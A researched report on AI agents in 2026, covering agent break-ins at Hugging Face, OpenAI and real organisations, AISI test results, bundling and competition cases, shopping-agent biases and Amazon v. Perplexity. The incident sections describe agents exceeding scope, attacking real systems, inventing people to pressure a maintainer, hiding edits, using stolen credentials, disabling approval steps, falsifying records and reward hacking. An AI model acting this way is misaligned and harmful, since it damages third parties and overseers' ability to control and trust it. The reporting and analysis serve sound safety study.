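The agents copied a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and put some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained enough control to change the company's private source code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had trouble investigating because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers. It used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to reconstruct about 17,600 events.

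OpenAI discovered the activity through a security alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running, but the company estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

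### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

In late September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Help Net Security lists the case among unsanctioned actions during testing but doesn't describe the agent's task, its safeguards or how the intrusion was discovered. The confirmed facts don't show that the agent saw patients' records, which a statistics portal may not hold.

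The number of known incidents has kept growing, so any count is likely to be out of date. OpenAI disclosed six in September under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months afterwards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

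Anthropic's case, disclosed at the end of July, looks more like a faulty test. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* explains that the company was evaluating its Claude models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation. A configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the incidents went back to April and that a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems.

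An agent told that its targets are simulated has less reason to hold back. By contrast, some of the OpenAI agents wrote that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, then attacked it anyway.

### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI had a similar incident in its own laboratory. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, its agents were trying to retrieve protected data from a simulated company network. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents also took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The breakdown by model below is derived from the report's figures.

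| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

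AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. But they noticed it through general network monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the agents, and by then the attack had been under way for some time.

Flaws in the test contributed to the attacks. According to OpenAI's account of the case, the instructions listed which networks the agents could attack and named some they couldn't, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and missing classifiers.

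Those conditions can't fully explain what happened, because in some runs an agent went outside the task even though it had the information it needed to succeed legitimately. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions, although some may have lacked the skill to do so.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model in a simulation of this situation. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time the agents couldn't reach live systems. Astra carried out a complete attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security doesn't report the number of runs, so the margin of error is unclear.

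The 29.2% figure applies to an agent that was already struggling. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave Astra a summary of failed attempts. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. An AI assistant that emails a colleague for approval and gets an automatic reply could make the same mistake.

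AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. It could have been more willing to attack because nobody would be harmed, or more careful because somebody might be watching.

OpenAI had similar concerns about a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, so OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays this account from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that doesn't prove it had solved the problem. Results for both versions on the same test of scope would be better evidence.

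### What carries over to personal agents?

A personal agent does different work from the models in these tests and has more safeguards. Dots' work does not include breaking into a program to pass a test, and OpenAI runs them with a confirmation policy and a second model that reviews certain commands. After the July breach, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ordinary ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. It found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x". This is strong evidence against applying the laboratory rates directly to consumer products, but OpenAI ran the test itself and published the ratio without the underlying rates.

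OpenAI also strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions before release, whether a user requested the actions or the model started them. AISI switched off the classifiers among these protections, so its 29.2% figure doesn't show how many such attacks the classifiers would have stopped.

However, the underlying models are closely related. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI launched Dots with GPT-6 Astra as its underlying model. If a safeguard misses a harmful action, preventing it depends on the model not attempting it.

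Agents can also overstep during ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it turned off the approval step for individual actions and then scheduled an automation. Astra did better than Sol overall but searched for credentials more often.

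Suppose the City Library's website shows no free rooms for the Leeds booking. The agent should tell the organiser and stop. An overly persistent agent might find a colleague's library password in the mailbox and use it to book a room reserved for staff. This takes no hacking skill, so a classifier that looks for cyberattacks might miss it.

OpenAI's tests of Dots, which found many small oversteps but no severe ones, are a better guide to everyday mistakes than the hacking tests. The complaints about Muse and Grok Bot also mostly concern unwanted purchases or access to private data, not attacks on other organisations. AISI reported no clear sign that agents outside testing had behaved like its test agents.

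A severe failure, even a rare one, would matter more with a more capable model. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the safeguards were off and no security team was defending the network. AISI had asked for the attack, so the result measures the models' ability, not whether they would exceed instructions. But an agent with this ability could do far more damage if it did.

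### Faulty tests, score-seeking or loss of control?

Security specialists tend to blame the tests. In the TechRadar article, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that instructions can't make up for weak infrastructure, because a persistent agent may find a forbidden route if one exists. On this view, laboratories should secure their test systems and give agents tasks they can complete. This explanation fits the Anthropic case well but fits Astra less well, since Astra sometimes ignored a clear statement of scope.

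OpenAI's investigation also points to training. Models learn partly by earning rewards for completed tasks, and they can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward, a problem called reward hacking. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its internal model, and that training had reinforced it. This fits the agents' focus on the scorer and the view of Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026), that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

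Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could help others cheat, so score-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. One volunteer with a large computing budget left wrote that its prospects were already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents work together, and the same training may explain this willingness to help.

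Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* that loss of control is already happening. He points out that the agents took over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. OpenAI also called it a warning shot.

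A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for at least 11 days in July. It could still stop them once it knew what they were doing, and its account describes no attempt by the agents to avoid being stopped. The breach was therefore a temporary and partial loss of control, made worse by poor monitoring.

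These explanations can all be true of the same incident. An impossible task can bring out a habit of cheating that the model learned in training, and people can lose control of the result even if no agent was trying to take control. The evidence on the July breach best supports this combination, but it doesn't show that the agents had a lasting aim of escaping human oversight.

Further experiments could show how much each cause contributes. If agents stop overstepping once they have solvable tasks, clear limits and normal safeguards, the tests were mostly the cause. If they overstep only when they can't earn a good score legitimately, and stop when they can safely report that a task is impossible, score-seeking is the better explanation. OpenAI now trains its models to make such reports. Researchers could also compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training to see whether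 it oversteps more often as cheating earns rewards.

Signs of a deeper control problem would include agents that deceive people when it doesn't help the task, gather access they don't need, or continue after being told to stop. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents in their data falsified parts of their own activity records. The trials were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. AISI's Mythos 5 agent deceived people, but it did so to complete its task.

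The METR investigation couldn't settle the matter. It didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had no access to the internal model and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations that trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other groups access to experimental models, intermediate versions and training data. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

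One recent case is harder to attribute to score-seeking. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context was reset. It never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training meant to protect users from hostile emails by making models resist prompt injection.

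## Does bundling strengthen the largest technology companies?

Bundling probably helps companies that already control a product people find hard to replace, such as WhatsApp or Microsoft Office. But no company yet controls the market for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the four main providers, are much younger than Google and Meta. Even so, competition authorities in Europe and Türkiye have intervened early because they fear that rivals could disappear before an ordinary investigation ends.

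### Why a company can earn more from a bundle

Suppose a company has two customers. Ana would pay up to $20 a month for a chatbot and $5 for an agent. Ben would pay $5 for the chatbot and $20 for the agent. If the company sells the products separately, its best price for each is $20. Ana buys the chatbot, Ben buys the agent, and the company earns $40. At $5 each it would sell both products to both customers but earn only $20.

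A bundle of the two products is worth $25 to Ana and $25 to Ben. At that price both buy it, so the company earns $50. The extra $10 goes to the company, because Ana and Ben pay exactly what the bundle is worth to them.

The gain comes from their different tastes. If Ana valued each product at $20 and Ben valued each at $5, the best bundle would earn $40, the same as separate sales.

Whether bundling pays also depends on the cost of running the agent. If the agent costs c dollars a month for each customer who has it, and the chatbot costs nothing, the bundle leaves the company with 50 − 2c and separate sales leave it with 40 − c. The bundle is better only if c is below $10. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but an agent uses computing power on every task. A flat-price bundle can therefore lose money unless most customers use the agent lightly or the provider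 limits heavy use. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, similarly said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* that he expected the free version of Muse to be enough for most people, and that the $20 and $100 plans help pay for the computing that heavy users need.

### When a bundle keeps a rival out

Now suppose a rival sells only an agent, which is as good as the company's own. A third customer, Cleo, values the chatbot and the agent at $20 each. (The bundle still earns more than separate sales if there are fewer than one customer like Cleo for every three like Ana or Ben.)

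If the company sold each product for $20, Cleo would buy the rival's agent at any price below that. But the bundle gives her products worth $40 to her for $25, so she comes out $15 ahead. The rival's agent is worth $20 to her, so the rival has to charge less than $5 to offer her a better deal. If it can't run an agent that cheaply, it loses her as a customer even though its product is equally good.

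The bundle doesn't protect the company in every case:

- Ben gains nothing from the bundle at $25, so the rival can win him at any price below $20.
- If the rival's agent is much better and Cleo values it at $35, the rival can charge her almost $20.
- If another company sells an equally good chatbot for $10, Cleo can combine it with the rival's agent, and the rival can charge almost $15.

A bundle is most likely to exclude rivals when customers can't replace one of its parts. Chatbots are easy to replace, and many are free, but a messaging app is much harder to replace if all of someone's friends use it. By this reasoning, competition authorities have more cause to worry about Meta adding an assistant to WhatsApp than about OpenAI adding an agent to ChatGPT.

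### Existing users and default settings

A large company can promote its agent to people who already use its other products. Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions* describes how Meta did this with its assistant, Meta AI. WhatsApp users in Türkiye could open it from an icon, the search bar or inside a chat, and they could not remove the icon. Muse also works through WhatsApp, as Shivam notes.

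Promotion doesn't guarantee use. WhatsApp has more than three billion users, but Muse had about 10 million downloads by November 2026. Muse was available only in the United States, so Codex is better evidence. Hardly any individual users took up Codex even after OpenAI opened it to free accounts.

Default settings are a stronger form of promotion, because people often keep whatever their phone came with. Apple and Samsung are building agent functions into Siri and Bixby, and Google's Gemini Spark works inside Gmail, Drive and Calendar.

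Google admitted in the Federal Court of Australia that it broke competition law through agreements with the phone companies Telstra and Optus. Google shared revenue with them, and they had to make it the default at every search access point on the Android phones they supplied. The court imposed a penalty of A$55 million. The payments suggest that Google expected users to choose its search engine less often without the defaults. But ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users even though OpenAI owns neither a phone nor an operating system.

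### Connectors, memory and new companies

Agents need access to other companies' services, and open standards have made that easier. Claude Duet connects to thousands of apps, although Anthropic owns none of the big email or calendar services. The open standards include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, Google's standards for communication and payments between agents, and OpenAI's standard for purchases. Google developed its payment standard with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

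However, a standard only specifies how two systems connect. The owner of a service can still refuse the connection, as Amazon did with Muse. Google, Microsoft and Meta own services that rival agents need, so they can give their own agents better access.

An agent's memory makes it harder to switch to another agent. The Leeds meeting organiser's agent has stored the fact that one colleague uses a wheelchair. If she switched, she would have to tell the new agent this, reconnect her accounts and set up her scheduled tasks again. Switching takes more effort with every month of use, especially for an always-on agent that learns from her daily routine.

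There is little public evidence on how often people switch agents. Muse's free version lets people try a second agent without paying for it. But most people have used these products for only a few months, so even if they switch often now, switching could still be hard once agents hold years of memories.

New companies are still entering the market. Perplexity released its agentic browser before OpenAI did, and The Indian Express reports that the startup Instinct raised $1 billion in its latest funding round. Investors evidently think a newcomer can compete, though a sum that large suggests entry is expensive.

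The rapid turnover of products is weaker evidence of competition, because a leading product can fail without its maker losing customers. Operator, Pulse and Atlas all disappeared within about two years of launch, but OpenAI replaced each with another OpenAI product.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival assistants

Companies use WhatsApp Business to exchange messages with customers. The makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity used it to offer their assistants inside WhatsApp, and Meta had given some AI companies technical help to do so. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed the terms to exclude any company whose main product on WhatsApp was an AI assistant. A shop could still use AI from one of Meta's rivals to answer questions about orders.

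Verdict's *EC signals interim measures over Meta’s WhatsApp AI restrictions* reports that Meta's ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp applied immediately to new ones and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. The European Commission said Meta AI was the only assistant available on WhatsApp from that date. The Commission had opened an investigation on 4 December, and in February it took the preliminary view that Meta was probably dominant in consumer messaging and probably abusing that position.

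Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was too high for them to sustain, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access without charge within five working days, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply.

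Meta said it would appeal. It argues that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. It also says people can find chatbots in app stores, on websites and on their devices, so WhatsApp isn't an important route to them (AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*).

That second argument is strong for ChatGPT, which was already popular, but weaker for a small newcomer that can't afford to advertise. Meta also places Meta AI prominently in WhatsApp, which suggests that it considers that position valuable. The Commission rejected both the claim that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

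Italy's competition authority opened its own investigation in July 2025 and has imposed temporary measures on Meta, so the EU case leaves out Italy. The Turkish Competition Board ordered Meta to let rival assistants back in on terms that don't make their service unworkable.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its home subscriptions for Word, Excel and other Office programs. In Australia it did this on 31 October 2024 and raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers could keep their old plan at the old price by choosing a "Classic" version, but Microsoft's emails didn't mention this option. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, subscribers learned of it only after they had started to cancel.

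The ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator, sued Microsoft in October 2025 on behalf of about 2.7 million customers. A week later, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to people who moved to a Classic plan, according to Maruccia's *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*.

Microsoft is nevertheless contesting the case. According to the law firm Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), Microsoft says that subscribers expect the software to keep changing, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. Maddocks thinks the company will struggle to persuade the court, because the emails presented a choice and left out the cheaper option.

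The lawsuit relies on consumer law and doesn't challenge the bundling itself. If the ACCC wins, Microsoft could still combine Copilot with Office, but it would have to be open about the alternative. That would also help distinguish subscribers who would gladly pay A$50 a year for Copilot from those who would pay nothing. Microsoft can't tell them apart by counting renewals from people who didn't know they had a choice.

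The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) started a similar investigation in July 2026. British customers on annual plans paid £25 a year more for the version with Copilot. The CMA wants people to be able to compare and choose between AI products. It can now decide consumer cases without going to court.

### Gemini in the Google search case

A US federal court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta extended the remedies beyond search to the Gemini app. Google may not sign exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. It also may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store, though it may still pay them to install it.

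The ban on tying Gemini to the app store directly addresses the exclusion problem, because phone makers can't easily replace that store. But Google is still allowed to pay for default positions, and a small company is unlikely to outbid it.

| Case | Type of law | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Meta and WhatsApp | Competition | Temporary order of June 2026; no final decision or appeal ruling known |
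| Italy: Meta and WhatsApp | Competition | Temporary measures; no final decision known |
| Türkiye: Meta and WhatsApp | Competition | Temporary measures and a full investigation |
| Australia: Microsoft and Copilot | Consumer | Defence filed by July 2026; no judgment known |
| UK: Microsoft and Copilot | Consumer | Investigation opened in July 2026; no finding known |
| US: Google and Gemini | Competition | Remedies ordered in September 2025 |

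### How agents choose products

An agent that shops for its user also influences which sellers succeed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ACES, a mock online shop whose pages each showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers asked three models to pick a good product for a typical person, without stating any other preferences. For each of eight product types, such as staplers and washing machines, they created 500 versions of the page with randomly varied positions, labels, prices and ratings. This randomization let them measure how each change affected the models' choices.

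Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice. It gives each product j a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price and other features. The chance that the agent picks the product is then:

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈))

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplied its odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The label would raise a 10% chance of selection (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

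The first row of figures below follows from the study's estimates for eight identical products. The next three rows each show how one change affects a product that starts with a 10% chance.

| Effect | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from the top row | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Chance with a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Chance with an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
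| Chance with a rating 0.1 points higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row would offset | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |

Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect, nor did giving them a plain text list instead of a web page. In simpler tests, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small.

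Sellers could exploit these habits. The researchers had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three-quarters of cases the new description made no significant difference, but in one case the product's share of choices rose by 23.6 percentage points.

The shop was much simpler than a real one and had no detailed product pages. The agent's own tendencies would also affect its choices less if a user gave it specific requirements. The study did not compare the agents with people, who also favour products near the top of a page.

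### Why the first offer often wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with invented customers and businesses, each represented by an AI agent. The customers' agents searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked the businesses' agents questions, compared offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

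Customers benefited only if an order included everything they needed:

Benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for all customers. They did worse with a realistic search, and worse still with longer lists of results. When the list grew from three results to 100, the total benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

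The agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and often paid without waiting for another. This does the customer no harm if later offers are no better. But if agents generally do it, a business gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its price. In the Leeds example, a hotel chain with an automated sales agent could win the booking before anyone at the City Library had read the request.

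Unlike the ACES agents, the leading models in this market showed almost no preference for businesses listed first in the search results. They could contact the businesses before choosing, which may explain the difference.

### Newer tests

Several studies from 2026 examine similar questions, though none repeats either experiment. They suggest that position has become less important for some models, while popularity claims still affect models' choices. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing the order of options altered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" to shopping options reduced accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points across the models tested. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models and more in people.

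In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a seller's claim is worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added a claim to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Their 113,472 trials covered seven models, including older ones such as GPT-4o. Six claims or wordings each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If a £700 room had the strongest of these advantages, the venue could charge about £150 more before the agent became as likely to choose an equally good rival.

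A popularity claim can be true and useful, so an agent isn't necessarily wrong to consider it. But sellers can write the claim themselves, and the agent may not check it.

### One agent choosing for millions

People make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out across a large market. Users of the same agent are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a million people each make a purchase, and each has an independent 1% chance of choosing badly. The number of bad purchases will rarely differ from 10,000 by more than a few hundred. If they all depend on one agent with a 1% chance of a fault that affects everyone, the average is still 10,000, but there will be either no bad purchases or a million.

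Real agents fall between these extremes, because the same model can choose differently on different runs. In the ACES tests, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 chose it about 25% of the time. If ten million people bought a watch from the test page through an agent, moving them all from GPT-4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4 would add about two million sales of that Fitbit. For staplers, the models never chose some brands.

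An update can have the same effect without anyone switching. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model went from tending to choose products in the bottom row to tending to choose those in the top row, and some products gained many sales at the expense of others. A seller could lose much of its business overnight without changing its product or price.

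The provider can correct a shared fault for everyone at once, but it has to notice the fault first. An agent that misreads "£14 a head" as £14 for the whole group could recommend the wrong venue to thousands of organisers, each of whom would see only one booking that looks cheap.

The provider may also profit from the agent's choices. Muse carries no advertising, but Wang told Axios that Meta was looking at ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta took a commission on sales, it would have a reason to make Muse favour sellers that paid more. Users would struggle to detect a small preference across millions of purchases because they couldn't see it in any single one.

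Competition between providers limits these risks because agents built on different models are less likely to share a fault, and users can leave an agent that serves them badly. Allouah and colleagues also propose that developers or outside testers test how each agent shops and publish the results, including how strongly it responds to position, price and labels. Repeating the tests after every model update would help sellers and regulators spot sudden shifts in demand that customers did not ask for.

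## May a website or app refuse a user's agent?

In the United States, a website can still ban users' agents in its terms of service and try to block them, but it can't count on anti-hacking law to keep them out. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that Perplexity had probably not broken that law when its browser, Comet, shopped on Amazon for users. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse the following month and cited its terms of service instead.

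### The user's tool or a separate visitor?

Perplexity compares Comet's agent to an ordinary browser. It argues that if a customer may open Amazon in Apple's Safari and let Safari fill in her address and card details, she should also be allowed to use a more capable program for the same shopping. Amazon treats the agent's visits as access by another company, which needs Amazon's consent as well as the customer's.

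The arguments for the user concern choice and competition. Customers already have the right to enter their accounts, compare products and buy them. A company that decides which agents may use its site has an incentive to admit only its own. Amazon has several, including Alexa for Shopping, and has little reason to let them tell customers that another shop is cheaper. Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an "exclusionary tactic" to protect these agents, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Perplexity also said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

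Amazon's first argument is that a shop has to deal with an agent's mistakes. If an attacker hijacks an agent inside a customer's account, or the agent orders the wrong item, the customer may well ask Amazon for a refund. In its cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that an earlier Perplexity service had risked making returns difficult because Perplexity managed the Amazon accounts that placed the orders.

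Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake. It earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*, and that revenue depends on people looking at pages with sponsored products. In the ACES shopping tests, a "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. If agents did most of the shopping, Amazon would still deliver the goods, but the agent's provider would have the customer's attention.

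The security argument for blocking agents is better than the advertising one because security protects customers as well as Amazon. But blocking agents serves both purposes, so outsiders can't easily tell which matters more to the company. A fair test would be whether Amazon admitted a secure agent that identified itself and ignored the advertisements.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Comet's agent shopped there anyway, without identifying itself. A browser sends each site a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. According to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Comet sent the same label as Google Chrome, so Amazon couldn't easily distinguish the agent from a person.

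Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's agent from Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The hours Amazon's staff spent on tools to detect and block Comet met the $5,000 requirement. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces the principle to Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine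 western states, held that a site could shut out another company even if users had shared their passwords with that company.

The Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the court that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers at all. His reasoning depends on how Comet works:

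1. The user asks the agent to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court took this description from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

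The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court classed the agent as a tool, which can't be "whoever", and concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers.

Amazon pointed out that a customer may ask for a stapler, but Perplexity's servers determine which pages to open and what to click. The court replied that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers. It accepted that a company might control an agent closely enough to count as entering the servers itself, but it didn't define how much control was enough.

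Two further points supported Perplexity. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity had been hacking Amazon, its customers could have been guilty of helping. Smith distinguished Power Ventures partly because the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's witnesses said the agent "may not" choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

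### What websites can still do

The ruling doesn't give users a right to use an agent on any site. Smith wrote that it does not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The decision also concerned a temporary order, so Amazon could still win at trial with better evidence.

The reasoning may not protect agents that run in the cloud. Muse and Dots browse from their providers' computers, which contact the shop directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that such agents carry a greater legal risk. Meta could answer that each cloud computer serves one user, at that user's request. The provider's liability could depend on where the agent runs, which the customer would hardly notice.

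Websites can also sue for breach of contract, unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, such as a server), according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. These claims can succeed even when a CFAA claim fails. The data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in the Ninth Circuit, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

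A contract claim against an agent's provider is complicated because the customers agreed to Amazon's terms and the provider may not have. Amazon could close its customers' accounts or even sue them, but that would be unpopular. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could accidentally get into legal trouble if every site wrote its own rules for ordinary browsing. He accepts that sites need some power to keep out hostile visitors, but expects them to claim more than they need.

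Technical barriers are often quicker than lawsuits. Sites can require a login, limit how many requests a visitor makes, or look for behaviour that seems automated. These methods can also obstruct human visitors, and an agent's developer can try to evade them. Amazon and Perplexity still disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed Comet's label after Amazon first blocked Comet.

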